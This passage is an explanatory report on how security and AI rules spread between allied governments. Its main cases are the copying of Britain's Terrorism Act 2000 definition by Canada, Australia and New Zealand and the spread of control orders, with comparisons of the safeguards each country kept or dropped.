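# How AI risk categories and safety rules spread between allied governments

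## How rules pass from one government to another

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of a rule changes the chance that another government adopts it. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, first among American cities and states and later among countries, on subjects including fluoride in drinking water, lotteries and the death penalty.

The same process applies to security law and AI regulation. Suppose Britain defines terrorism to include damage to property, the EU sets a computing-power threshold above which AI models carry extra duties, or a ministry sets up an institute to test new models before release. Do allied governments adopt the same definition or threshold, or set up a similar institute, and do they also copy any protections in the original, such as court approval or an expiry date?

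*Allied governments* are states that have defence, intelligence or close economic agreements with one another, chiefly the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), the members of NATO and the EU, Japan and South Korea. A *category* is a class that lawmakers create to attach consequences to everything inside it. Examples are "terrorist act" and "high-risk AI", the EU's class of AI uses, such as hiring and policing, that carry the heaviest duties. A *threshold* is a number that triggers a duty, such as the blood-alcohol limit for drivers or a limit on the computation used to train a model. An *evaluation regime* is a set of rules for who tests a thing, when, and what follows from a bad result. Regulators crash-test new cars under one such regime, and in AI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models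 for dangerous abilities.

A *safeguard* is any part of a rule that limits a power or makes a duty effective. For example, a sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless parliament renews it. Safeguards in anti-terrorism law mostly restrain the state, but many in AI law bind companies, since a duty to publish a safety plan has little effect without a penalty for ignoring it.

### Four channels

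The standard account of how rules spread comes from *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which sought to explain why privatisation, open capital markets and democracy had reached so much of the world within a generation. The share of countries that were democracies, for instance, rose from under 30 per cent in 1980 to almost 60 per cent in 2000. The paper describes four ways other countries' earlier choices can shape a government's own: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) then measured all four in a setting with far more data than world politics offers.

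The study tracked smoking policy in the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people. For every year from 1975 to 2000, it recorded whether each city restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. For each policy, a city drops out of the data after the year it adopts, so the model estimates the odds that a city without the policy will adopt it in a given year. The model also accounts for the city's size, income and education, smoking and tobacco growing in the state, and the year.

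A government *learns* when evidence from elsewhere changes its beliefs about what a policy does. Simmons and colleagues propose testing whether success abroad makes adoption at home more likely, as it should if learning drives adoption. Governments may still draw the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues cite Lee and Strang's work on cuts in public employment among rich countries, whose governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did. Shipan and Volden could not observe success city by city, so they measured the opportunity to learn by the share of the state's population that already lived under the same kind of law. An increase of ten percentage points in that share raised a city's odds of adopting by 49 per cent. Governments can learn in this sense only from policies with a track record, and most AI rules are too new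 to have one.

In *competition*, a government changes a rule because a rival's rule threatens to draw away investment, exports or customers. The rivals that matter are its economic equals. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons, whose work appeared alongside the 2006 article, found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors had signed. In the smoking study, competition discouraged cities from acting, since a council may fear that diners will drive to the next town. A city with three neighbours of its own size, none of which had restricted smoking, had 14 per cent lower odds of acting than a city with no near neighbours. Competition can also raise standards, as in the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread because of the pull of the EU market.

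In *coercion*, a stronger party changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. The standard example is the conditions on a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Coercion can also be softer. Once dominant countries settle on a standard, as they did with the Basel Accord in financial regulation, smaller ones may have little choice but to join. Simmons and colleagues argue that to show coercion, a researcher has to name the coercer, show that it favoured the policy, and trace how its pressure reached the adopter. American states can coerce their own cities, and this hindered the spread of rules. Where a state law pre-empted local rules, the odds that a city would pass its own fell by 94 per cent, while a state law in itself lowered them by 26 per cent.

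*Emulation* means copying another actor, whatever it does. Shipan and Volden, who call this imitation, distinguish it from learning. A child who avoids a hot stove after watching someone else touch it has learned, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. They tested for imitation by checking whether the nearest larger city already had the policy. Considered alone, this made a city three times as likely to adopt the policy in any given year, but much of that effect turned out to be learning. With all four channels in one model, the coefficient fell by more than half, to 0.456, or odds about 1.6 times as high. When they used the larger neighbour's policy from two years earlier, the effect shrank further, by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Smaller cities imitated more and learned less, probably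 because their governments are smaller and less professional.

Cities within one country differ greatly from sovereign allies, so these numbers should not be applied to allied governments. If the pattern does hold between countries, emulation is the main concern for safeguards. A government that copies a partner's rule within months, because of the partner's standing, has had little time to ask which parts of the rule made it acceptable in the partner's country.

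### Networks of officials

Allied governments also pass rules to one another through regular meetings of their officials. Tim Legrand, of the Australian National University, has done the most to document this. Legrand (2016) identified 23 networks of senior officials among the "Anglosphere" states, the same five countries as the Five Eyes. He counted any ongoing relationship among more than two of the states as a network, and drew his information from ten confidential interviews with Australian, Canadian, British and American officials between 2012 and 2015. He describes policy transfer in these networks as iterative, which fits officials who meet year after year better than the idea of a single borrowing does.

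In 2020, *From Insularity to Exteriority*, an article for the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa, put the number of networks at nearly forty. The higher count may partly reflect longer searching as well as growth. The networks cover immigration, policing, law, economic policy and more. The attorneys general meet as a "Quintet", and the immigration and border agencies as the Migration 5 and Border 5. In 2016 the financial-crime supervisors of the five countries opened joint talks with the money-transfer firms Western Union, MoneyGram and Ria. The five governments have also agreed principles for technology companies on child exploitation and on access to encrypted data. Some networks include other countries, such as a social-security group with Ireland as a member, which Vucetic lists in *The Anglosphere beyond Security*.

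Learning, soft coercion and emulation can all happen in such a meeting, so the networks are a permanent setting for the other motives rather than a fifth motive for adopting a rule. But when five governments draft a set of principles together, none of them is copying another's rule, so it is misleading to look for the country that went first.

It is harder to say how much the networks explain. Ten interviews, all with people who had taken part or supported those who did, show that rules can pass between governments this way, but not how much law has. The networks also do not form a single system. Network for Strategic Analysis' *Understanding the Five Eyes* gives the example of the five countries' passport group, which has little to do with the conferences of their defence ministers. This matters for safeguards because the networks Legrand names in the 2020 article bring together the ministers,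 regulators and agencies that use powers or enforce duties, but not the parliamentary committees and independent reviewers that look after many of the limits. The five countries' intelligence watchdogs do have their own council, but powers may well have a more established route between allies than the checks on them.

### Similar laws without copying

Two governments can adopt the same rule without one copying the other. A terrorist attack or a startling new AI model can present every government with the same problem at the same time, and similar ministries may well reach similar answers. Simmons and colleagues faced this objection in their own field, where Frieden and Rogowski had argued that falling transport and communication costs pushed all countries toward open markets at once. They therefore assume that each government decides independently unless evidence shows otherwise.

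Governments can also adopt similar laws because they share an obligation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, UN Security Council Resolution 1373 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, so many states passed similar statutes without needing to consult one another's laws.

Rules also spread through advisers that governments share. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) describes how the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that gives "model bills" to state lawmakers, helped spread "Stand Your Ground" laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defence. In an article for the London School of Economics (2015), Garrett and Jansa compared the texts of state laws on two issues, using software like that used to detect plagiarism. They found that legislators had tended to work from interest groups'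 drafts rather than other states' laws, although the statutes alone would have suggested that states were copying one another.

Researchers have several ways to tell these explanations apart, but none is sufficient alone. Dates can rule an explanation out, because a law cannot be based on a later one. They prove little else, since a shared shock also leads governments to pass similar laws at about the same time. Geography has the same weakness. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022) covers over 700 state policies from seven decades and finds that proximity best predicted adoption between 1950 and 2000. Neighbouring states watch one another, but they also share industries and problems.

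Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing. *Text as Policy* presents an algorithm that searches for matching sequences of words and tests it on 500,000 American state bills. Bills had much text in common when their sponsors had similar politics or when the National Conference of State Legislatures had filed them under the same policy. States also shared more text if other research had found that one borrowed from the other. The method works less well between allied governments, because drafting offices rewrite foreign clauses in their own style and translation into Japanese or Korean erases the original wording. It also can't reveal a common adviser unless the comparison includes the adviser's draft, which is what made Garrett and Jansa's result possible.

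In consultation papers, explanatory notes and speeches, drafters often name the foreign rules they used as a model. These references are the most direct evidence of intent, but they can mislead, because a minister may cite a respected ally to make a decision look ordinary when the reasons for it were domestic.

Statistical models can separate the channels, but they need many cases. The combined model in the smoking study uses 32,810 observations, one for each city, policy and year. The Five Eyes are five countries, and even twenty governments would be a very small sample. For allies, the argument therefore has to rest mostly on dates, wording and drafters' own accounts. This evidence is often enough to establish that a government borrowed a rule, but seldom enough to be sure which channel the rule came through.

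### What changes on the way

Later adopters change the rules they borrow, which researchers call reinvention. The clearest measurements again come from American states. Hansen, Jansa and Gray, in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2018), gathered the bill texts of 12 policies that spread across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014 and scored how closely each adopter's text resembled those of earlier adopters. They used cosine similarity, which usually compares how often each word appears in two texts. Texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Legislatures with fewer resources copied more, most likely because they lacked money for staff.

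Copying by poor legislatures can preserve safeguards, because a parliament that copies a statute whole copies its exemptions and expiry date along with its powers. A well-staffed parliament can improve the safeguards or cut them. Readers cannot tell which from a similarity score, because a long act that has lost one clause, such as the one that sends a decision to a judge, still scores close to 1. They have to compare the acts clause by clause to find the loss.

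Even a rule copied in full may not work as the original did. Sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where an organisation adopts the form of a rule without its function. Simmons and colleagues, in a 2006 article, cite Strang and Chang's study of International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. The others lacked the means, and Simmons and colleagues suggest that their signatures reflected the strength of the international norm more than bad faith. Safeguards are especially prone to decoupling because an independent reviewer needs a budget, access to secret files and a parliament that reads the reports, and drafters cannot copy those from another country's statute book.

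*Convergence in form* occurs when governments use the same words, categories or institutions, and *convergence in force* occurs when they impose comparable binding duties with comparable means of enforcement. Neither is the same as diffusion. Gilardi (2016) points out that convergence, the degree to which states' policies grow more alike, can prompt a study of diffusion but is not the subject of such a study. Gilardi adds that decisions to abandon a policy can also spread, so diffusion may loosen rules.

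*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur within 15 words of one another in official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025. "Safety" is closest to "health" and "security" in the EU texts and to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American ones, while its Chinese counterpart, *anquan*, is closest to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. Word counts are limited support for that conclusion, particularly since the collection mixes a binding EU statute, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which would differ in language whatever their subject. The narrower finding that a shared term is weak evidence of a shared rule is still reasonably safe.

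A search for identical clauses could also miss real agreement. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They argue that different instruments can achieve the same result. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, the EU relies on legal compliance, while ASEAN relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. But ministerial statements and strategies record what governments intend. Showing that these approaches produce the same accountability would require evidence of what companies did afterwards. Without it, a voluntary standard should not be treated as equal in force to a legal duty backed by a fine.

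### Five questions for a borrowed rule

The distinctions above come down to five questions, which apply to an anti-terrorism power as well as to a threshold for AI models.

1. *What was copied?* It may be a word, a number, a whole clause or an institution, and the answer needs the texts side by side.
2. *By which channel?* Learning, competition, coercion, emulation and networks of officials leave different traces, and a shared shock, treaty or adviser has to be ruled out before any of them gets the credit.
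3. *Which safeguards did the original have?* Some sit in the same clause as the power. Others are in a separate act, in a court's case law or in the habits of a parliament, where a foreign drafter can easily overlook them.
4. *Which of them arrived, and when?* A safeguard that turns up five years after the power has left five years of decisions without it.
5. *What made them hold?* A court, an expiry date, a funded reviewer or a foreign partner that withholds something valuable can each keep a safeguard working after the government that adopted it has lost interest.

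## The British definition of terrorism and its copies

In the thirteen months after 11 September 2001, Canada, Australia and New Zealand each added a general definition of terrorism to their law. A UN resolution required them to make terrorism a crime but left the definition to them. The best existing definition in English was Britain's, which had been in force only since February 2001.

### The British text

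Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* has three tests, and an act or a threat must normally meet all of them.

1. The action involves serious violence against a person or serious damage to property, endangers someone else's life, creates a serious risk to public health or safety, or aims seriously to disrupt an electronic system.
2. The person behind it means either to influence the government or to intimidate people, whether the whole public or one group.
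3. Its purpose is to advance a political, religious or ideological cause.

The second test does not apply if the action involves firearms or explosives. According to the *Terrorism Act 2000* explanatory notes, this is so that the assassination of a key individual counts even if the killer had no wider audience in mind. The definition also covers acts abroad and acts against foreign governments. Parliament has widened it twice, adding international governmental organisations to the second test in 2006 and racial causes to the third in 2008.

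The previous British definition, which applied to Irish and international terrorism, was "the use of violence for political ends", including violence meant to put the public in fear. The drafters of the 2000 Act also wanted to cover religious and ideological motives, and acts that are not violent in themselves but could do great harm, such as cutting off water or power.

The definition is very broad. Nearly every campaigner hopes to influence the government for a political cause, which meets the second and third tests, so whether the definition covers them depends on the first. Section 1 has no exemption for protest or for fighting in a war, and the limits on its use come from elsewhere. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to most prosecutions, ministers have discretion over which groups to ban, an independent reviewer reports every year, and the courts apply the Human Rights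 Act.

Section 1 determines when other powers and offences apply, but does not itself create an offence. There are hundreds of these powers and offences, according to *What would a good definition of ‘terrorism’ look like?* (Tecca, 2026), written for the civil liberties group Liberty.

### Three copies

The Canadian government introduced its bill on 15 October 2001, less than five weeks after the attacks, and Parliament passed it by the end of the year. Australia took until mid-2002, partly because of an election and the government's lack of a Senate majority. In *A Comparison of Australian and Canadian Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2007), Kent Roach, a law professor at the University of Toronto, finds that both countries followed section 1 of the British Act in covering politically or religiously motivated property damage and interference with essential services. He had traced the Act's spread in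 an earlier book chapter, "The Post 9/11 Migration of Britain's Terrorism Act, 2000".

The UN resolution explains why the three countries legislated at the same time, but not why they share wording. Countries under the same obligation adopted definitions that *Defining Terrorism in International Law* calls "startlingly diverse", so the common phrase about political, religious or ideological causes is good evidence of borrowing. How the text spread is less clear. Learning is unlikely, since the British Act had been in force for only seven months when the attacks happened. Emulation fits better, encouraged by a shared legal tradition and the need to legislate quickly.

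New Zealand's Terrorism Suppression Act 2002 lists the same causes as the British definition, but its clause about compelling a government or an international organisation "to do or abstain from doing any act" comes from the 1999 UN convention on terrorist financing.

The table compares the four definitions as their parliaments first passed them.

| Element | UK (2000) | Canada (2001) | Australia (2002) | New Zealand (2002) |
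|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Serious damage | Substantial damage, if likely to endanger life, health or safety or cause serious injury | Serious damage | Serious damage to valuable or important property, if likely to harm people or infrastructure |
| Disrupting services | Electronic systems | Any essential service, facility or system | Electronic systems, including transport and utilities | Infrastructure, if likely to endanger life |
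| Aim towards government | Influence | Compel (also covers persons and organisations) | Coerce, or influence by intimidation | Unduly compel (also covers international organisations) |
| Aim towards the public | Intimidate | Intimidate with regard to security, including economic security | Intimidate | Induce terror in a civilian population |
| Cause | Political, religious or ideological | Same | Same | Same |
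| Protest | No exemption | Exempt from the clause on services, unless meant to harm or endanger people | Exempt from the whole definition, unless meant to harm or endanger people | Protest alone is not enough to infer a terrorist purpose |
| Lawful acts of war | No exemption | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt |

The Canadian and Australian copies have protections that the British original lacks, which came out of domestic politics. The first drafts in both countries exempted only "lawful" protests and strikes. Critics pointed out that a wildcat strike or an unauthorised march could then count as terrorism, and both governments deleted "lawful". Australia also added a requirement of coercion or intimidation after an outcry from legal and community groups, which thought "influence" alone was far too broad. Roach concludes that support for protest did not depend on a constitutional bill of rights,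 since Canada has one, the Charter, and Australia does not.

Some changes widened the definition instead. Canada extended the second test to acts that compel any person. Roach thinks this was probably meant to protect companies from radical animal-rights, anti-globalisation and Aboriginal campaigners. A robber also compels a person, so Canada relies more on the third test to separate terrorism from ordinary crime.

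### One protest under four laws

Suppose that campaigners who want the government to stop licensing arms exports check that a factory is empty, then break in at night and wreck machinery worth a million pounds. Nobody is hurt.

In Britain, campaigners who damage property to influence the government for a political cause are committing terrorism if a court regards the damage as serious, even if they took care to avoid hurting anyone.

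In Canada, wrecking machines in an empty building is very unlikely to be terrorism, because property damage counts only if it is likely to hurt or endanger people. The Australian definition includes serious property damage without that condition, but the campaigners could rely on the exemption for protest, since they did not intend to harm or endanger anyone. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the campaigners meant to coerce or intimidate the government. In New Zealand, as in Canada, the damage would have to be likely to hurt or endanger people.

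Suppose the same group shuts down a city's rail booking and signalling computers for a morning, after making sure every train has stopped safely. The British definition again applies if the disruption is serious. In Canada the act falls within the clause on essential services, so the group would have to rely on the protest exemption. A Canadian judge might doubt that sabotaging computers is "protest", although the deletion of "lawful" means that illegality alone does not settle the matter. The same doubt would arise in Australia. New Zealand's clause would apply only if the shutdown was likely to endanger life.

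All four definitions could apply if the campaigners had meant to put passengers' lives at risk. None would apply to a sacked employee who wrecked the factory out of spite, because spite is not a political, religious or ideological cause.

The Australian and British definitions are close relatives, yet a subsection of a few dozen words changes the result for the factory.

### The same words in different courts

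Canada's courts were the first of the four to face a serious challenge to the third test. Momin Khawaja, an Ottawa software developer who had built a remote detonator for a group planning fertiliser bombings in Britain, was the first person charged under Canada's 2001 law. In 2006, before his trial, Justice Rutherford held that requiring a political, religious or ideological purpose violated the Charter's guarantees of freedom of expression, religion and association. He reasoned that police and prosecutors who must prove such a motive will inevitably scrutinise people's beliefs.

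He cut the requirement, which the government had defended as a limit on the law, and left the rest of the definition in place. Although the ruling favoured civil liberties, it made the definition broader, as Roach points out, because prosecutors no longer had to prove a motive.

The Court of Appeal for Ontario restored the requirement in 2010, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed unanimously in *R v Khawaja* (2012). The Supreme Court held that the Charter does not protect violence or threats of violence as expression, and it found no evidence that the clause discouraged people from voicing their opinions. The court said that if police single people out for their religion, the fault lies with the officers' conduct, which a defendant can challenge separately. The judges could also rely on a sentence Parliament had added during the bill's passage, which states that expressing a political,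 religious or ideological belief is not in itself terrorist activity. Roach calls this sentence unique to Canada.

Australian discussion of the same clause has mostly been about how it protects defendants. Courts there have acquitted people of terrorism offences because prosecutors could not prove a political or religious motive, and two reviews in 2006 recommended keeping the requirement.

In the leading British case, *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that "terrorism" includes attacks by a non-state armed group on soldiers in an armed conflict. Mohammed Gul, a law student in London, had posted videos online praising insurgent attacks on coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a jury convicted him of disseminating terrorist publications. The court found the wording of the definition clear and saw no reason in international law or the Human Rights Act to read an exception into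 it.

The court was plainly uncomfortable with this result and said that a narrower definition would be welcome. The prosecution had argued that the need for official consent limits the definition's reach. The judges replied that Parliament had in effect left it to an appointee of the executive to decide which conduct is criminal. The Canadian and New Zealand statutes exempt acts that comply with the law of armed conflict, so insurgents who follow that law would fall outside their definitions, although many of the attacks in such videos would probably still fall within them.

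Constitutions account for part of the difference. A Canadian judge can strike out a clause that violates the Charter, as Rutherford did. A British judge can interpret a statute to fit the European Convention on Human Rights or declare the two incompatible, but must still apply the statute. The wording of section 1 therefore matters more in Britain than similar wording does in Canada, yet the British text contains fewer limits. Australia has no national bill of rights, so defendants there depend heavily on the exemptions that campaigners obtained in 2002.

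Officials can limit the use of a terrorism law as much as judges can. After police raids in New Zealand in 2007, the Solicitor-General, David Collins, refused to allow charges under the Terrorism Suppression Act and called the law unnecessarily complex and incoherent. In 2021, parliament made the law's definition of a terrorist act easier to meet by replacing "induce terror in" with "intimidate".

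### Palestine Action

The factory example is close to the real case of Palestine Action, a British direct-action group that mostly targeted defence firms. In June 2025 activists broke into the Royal Air Force base at Brize Norton and damaged two planes, and the following month the government banned the group as a terrorist organisation (Tobin, 2026, *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*). The ban made it a crime to belong to the group or to invite support for it. Police have since made mass arrests at protests, and more than 700 cases were pending by June 2026 (The Jewish Chronicle, 2026, *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead*).

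An independent commission on counter-terrorism law, quoted by Middle East Eye, described Palestine Action as the first group Britain had banned mainly for serious damage to property. It also criticised the government for putting the group in a single order with two others, the Maniacs Murder Cult and the Russian Imperial Movement, which meant members of parliament could not vote against one ban without voting against all three.

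Three High Court judges found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful in February 2026. In June five Court of Appeal judges reversed that ruling and called the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with freedom of expression, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action proscription is lawful, Court of Appeal rules* (2026). Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment. She argued, among other things, that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the group was not a "non-violent protest group", according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026).

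The dispute is largely about proportionality, because the British definition leaves little room to argue that serious damage to military aircraft for a political cause is not terrorism. In Canada or Australia, the lawyers would have had to argue about the definition first. The ban might have survived even there, since the government's case did not rest on property damage alone. Serious violence against a person meets the first test in all four countries, and when Hall (2026) published *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, members of the group were awaiting the outcome of criminal proceedings over an alleged 2024 attack on the defence firm Elbit Systems.

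### Should the definition be narrower?

Supporters of a broad definition make three arguments. The first is that the law needs to be flexible because attackers change their methods and motives faster than parliaments change statutes. The British definition, written in 2000, already covered attacks on computer systems. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who was Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, thinks this flexibility lets the law cope with newer and more muddled ideologies.

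The second argument is that the authorities have discretion, since a group that meets the definition does not have to be banned. Since 2019, Hall has attended almost all the meetings of the official group that advises on bans, and he reports that its members seriously challenge one another on whether a ban would be in the public interest. He also believes police and ministers hold back because they know they could lose exceptional powers by abusing them. The third argument is that regular review catches mistakes.

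Critics answer that discretion is a poor substitute for a clear rule. Greene (2017) argues in *Defining Terrorism* that a single definition for every purpose is bound to be broad, and that this harms the principle of legality, under which people should be able to tell what the law forbids. Hall himself writes that courts "only lightly question" the factual basis of government assessments of national security risk, so judicial review is a weaker check than it looks. After the Court of Appeal's ruling on Palestine Action, Green concluded in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that ministers now have broad powers to match an already broad law.

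The argument from discretion is even weaker for a country that copies the text, because that country may well apply the broad definition less cautiously than the government that wrote it. Canada and New Zealand also copied the requirement of official consent to prosecute. But copying a statute does not reproduce a committee's habit of internal argument, and Australia had no counterpart to the independent reviewer until 2010.

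Proposals in Britain would bring section 1 closer to its copies. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* sets out 113 recommendations, made in November 2025 after three years of work by the commission that criticised the Palestine Action order. According to Professional Security, the commission would replace "influence" with an intention to "coerce, compel, or subvert" a government. Property damage would count only if it seriously endangered life, national security or public safety, or involved arson, explosives or firearms. This might still cover the damage at Brize Norton, since a government could argue that damaging military planes endangers national security. The commission was not an official body, and the government does not have to act on its report.

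Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), Jake Blight, reviewed the country's definition of terrorism, and the government released his final report on 19 November 2026. For the review, he commissioned a comparison of the Five Eyes definitions, Hardy, Ananian-Welsh and colleagues' *United Nations and Five Eyes comparison* (2025). INSLM's *Defining terrorism* notes that Australia's definition has not changed since 2002, but the number and reach of the powers attached to it have grown a great deal.

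Blight recommended making threats a separate offence and specifying when damage to property or electronic systems counts, according to So's *Law Council lauds report on Criminal Code’s ‘terrorist act’ definition* (2026). He would also drop the word "religious" and define ideology widely enough to include religious beliefs, so that the law no longer singles out religious communities. This responds to the trial judge's concern about stigma in *Khawaja* but keeps the motive requirement. The Lowy Institute's *Defining terrorism, but what about the politics?* adds that the report would exclude acts in armed conflict, an exemption that *Gul* showed was missing from British law. One proposal would widen the definition to include coercing international organisations, which Canada has covered since 2001 and Britain since 2006, the year an Australian parliamentary committee first recommended the change.

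Others want to keep the current text. In a submission from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *INSLM review of the definition of a ‘terrorist act’*, Coyne, Taylor and Thomson (2025) argue that foreign comparisons should carry the least weight in the review. They count seven earlier reviews, none of which led to a change. *Why Australia's terrorism definition still works*, published in the institute's The Strategist, argues for keeping the protest exemption without widening it, and for keeping serious property damage in the definition.

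Australia's states gave the federal parliament the power to legislate on terrorism. In return, the Criminal Code requires a majority of the states and territories, including at least four states, to approve amendments to its terrorism provisions. This makes it equally difficult for the federal government to widen the definition after an attack or to adopt Blight's narrower one.

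## Control orders, secret evidence and independent review

A control order restricts the daily life of someone the state regards as a terrorist threat, without convicting them of the conduct it fears. It can impose a curfew and an electronic tag, ban contact with named people, and limit travel, work and the use of phones or computers. Because it is a civil order, the authorities do not have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, but breaking the order is a crime.

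Britain created control orders after losing a court case. Since late 2001, ministers had been able to detain foreign terrorist suspects without trial if they could not deport them. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because British suspects who posed the same threat stayed free. The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 replaced detention with control orders, which could apply to suspects of any nationality. Parliament passed it that March after a sitting of more than thirty hours, during which the House of Lords pressed for an expiry date and won a yearly vote on renewal.

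### Nine months from London to Canberra

In July 2005 suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network. The Australian government proposed its own control orders in September. It wanted the consent of state and territory leaders, who agreed on 27 September on condition that the powers expired after ten years. Australians first read the draft when Jon Stanhope, who led the Australian Capital Territory's government, put the confidential text on his website. Parliament enacted the control orders in December in the Anti-Terrorism Act (No 2) 2005.

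The name, date and restrictions all suggest that Australia modelled its control orders on Britain's. Australia can hardly have been learning from British experience, because the British orders were only six months old and had no record to learn from. Britain's original reason for the orders did not apply in Australia either. Britain had introduced them as a milder substitute for a detention power that judges had rejected, but Australia had no such power to replace and added control orders to its existing law.

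| Limit | Britain, March 2005 | Australia, December 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the order | Home Secretary, normally with a judge's permission | A federal court, on a police application that the Attorney-General has approved |
| Proof | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | Balance of probabilities |
| Length of an order | 12 months, renewable | 12 months, with no cap on successive orders |
| Expiry of the power | Every year, unless Parliament renews it | After ten years |
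| Rights law | Human Rights Act | No national bill of rights |
| Secret evidence | A special advocate challenges it | No special advocate |
| Independent reviewer | Reports every year | None |

The Australian statute set a stricter test for making an individual order. A court had to be satisfied that the person was more likely than not involved in terrorism, or that the order was more likely than not to help prevent it, whereas a British minister needed only a reasonable suspicion. The British Act also provided for a harsher order, amounting to house arrest, which only a court could make on the higher standard, but no government used it. Australia left out the British checks that sat outside the clause creating the power, namely the yearly vote, the rights statute, the reviewer and the lawyer who tests secret evidence.

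### Three judgments

In *JJ* (2007), the Law Lords considered six men who had to stay in one-bedroom flats for 18 hours a day and could receive only visitors whom the Home Office had cleared. They held by three votes to two that this amounted to deprivation of liberty under Article 5 of the Convention, which an ordinary control order could not impose. Lord Brown, in the majority, suggested that 16 hours would be acceptable, and the government treated this as the limit from then on.

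In *AF (No 3)* (2009), nine Law Lords followed a European Court of Human Rights ruling from earlier that year and held that a person under a control order must know enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions. A hearing was unfair if the government's open case consisted only of general assertions and the decisive evidence stayed secret. The Home Secretary revoked AF's order rather than disclose more.

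The Australian test case involved Jack Thomas, a Melbourne man who had trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. His conviction for taking the group's money was overturned in August 2006 because the confession he gave in custody in Pakistan was not voluntary. Within days, a federal magistrate placed him under a control order, the first imposed on an Australian. He had to stay at home from midnight to 5 a.m., report to police three times a week and avoid contact with a list of people that included Osama bin Laden. In *Thomas v Mowbray* (2007), the High Court upheld the control order law by five votes to two.

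The High Court had to decide whether the federal parliament had the constitutional power to pass such a law, and whether making these orders was proper work for a court. Justice Hayne, dissenting, thought the statutory test too vague for a judge to apply as law. Nobody could invoke a constitutional right to argue that the order itself went too far, which was the question in *JJ*.

A bill of rights does not fully explain the different outcomes, because the curfew was 18 hours in *JJ* and only five hours for Thomas, which British courts would easily have upheld. No Australian court has had to rule on an order as severe as those in *JJ*. The Australian statute did allow one at the time, since Williams (2011) wrote in *A Decade of Australian Anti-Terror Laws* that control orders could impose house arrest for up to a year. The statute now limits home confinement to 12 hours in any 24, which is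 stricter than the British judges required.

### Replacement in Britain, expansion in Australia

Britain placed 52 people under control orders. In December 2011 a new coalition government, whose Liberal Democrat members had promised to scrap the orders, replaced them with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs). Ministers needed a reasonable belief, rather than a suspicion, that a person had been involved in terrorism. They could no longer make someone move to another town, and they had to end each TPIM after two years unless the person engaged in new terrorism-related activity.

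Parliament later changed these limits twice. In 2015, after two men had absconded, it restored forced relocation but raised the standard of proof to the balance of probabilities. In 2021 it lowered the standard back to reasonable belief and extended the maximum duration to five years, although Hall, then the independent reviewer, had questioned the need for a lower standard. Allies that copied the British rules in 2012, 2016 and 2022 would each have adopted different limits.

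TPIMs are rare. Jarvis (2026), in *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures*, reported two notices in force on 30 November 2025 and no new ones in the previous three months. The Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026) reported that a similar power against people working for hostile states, in force since December 2023, had not been used by April 2026.

Australia kept control orders, which were meant for people the state could not convict, but now uses them mainly to supervise people it has convicted. Before 2014, only Thomas and the former Guantánamo detainee David Hicks had received one. From then until about 2020, police obtained thirteen interim orders, of which courts had confirmed eight, according to Ferris (2023), in *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023*, a parliamentary library briefing. Most of the recipients had already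 served sentences for terrorism offences. In August, Rowland and Burke (2026), in *Bolstering Australia’s Counter-Terrorism Laws*, announced a bill that would make control orders the main federal tool for managing serious terrorist offenders after release.

New Zealand declined to introduce control orders in 2005 but adopted them in December 2019. The High Court makes the orders, which at first applied only to people who had taken part in terrorism overseas, according to Scoop's *NZ safer as Terrorism Suppression Bill becomes law*. This narrow scope had helped justify the law. In 2021, Parliament extended the orders to people convicted and imprisoned for terrorism offences in New Zealand, according to Inside Government.

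### Lawyers who cannot talk to their clients

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the government's secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. Once the advocate has read the material, the two can usually communicate only with official permission.

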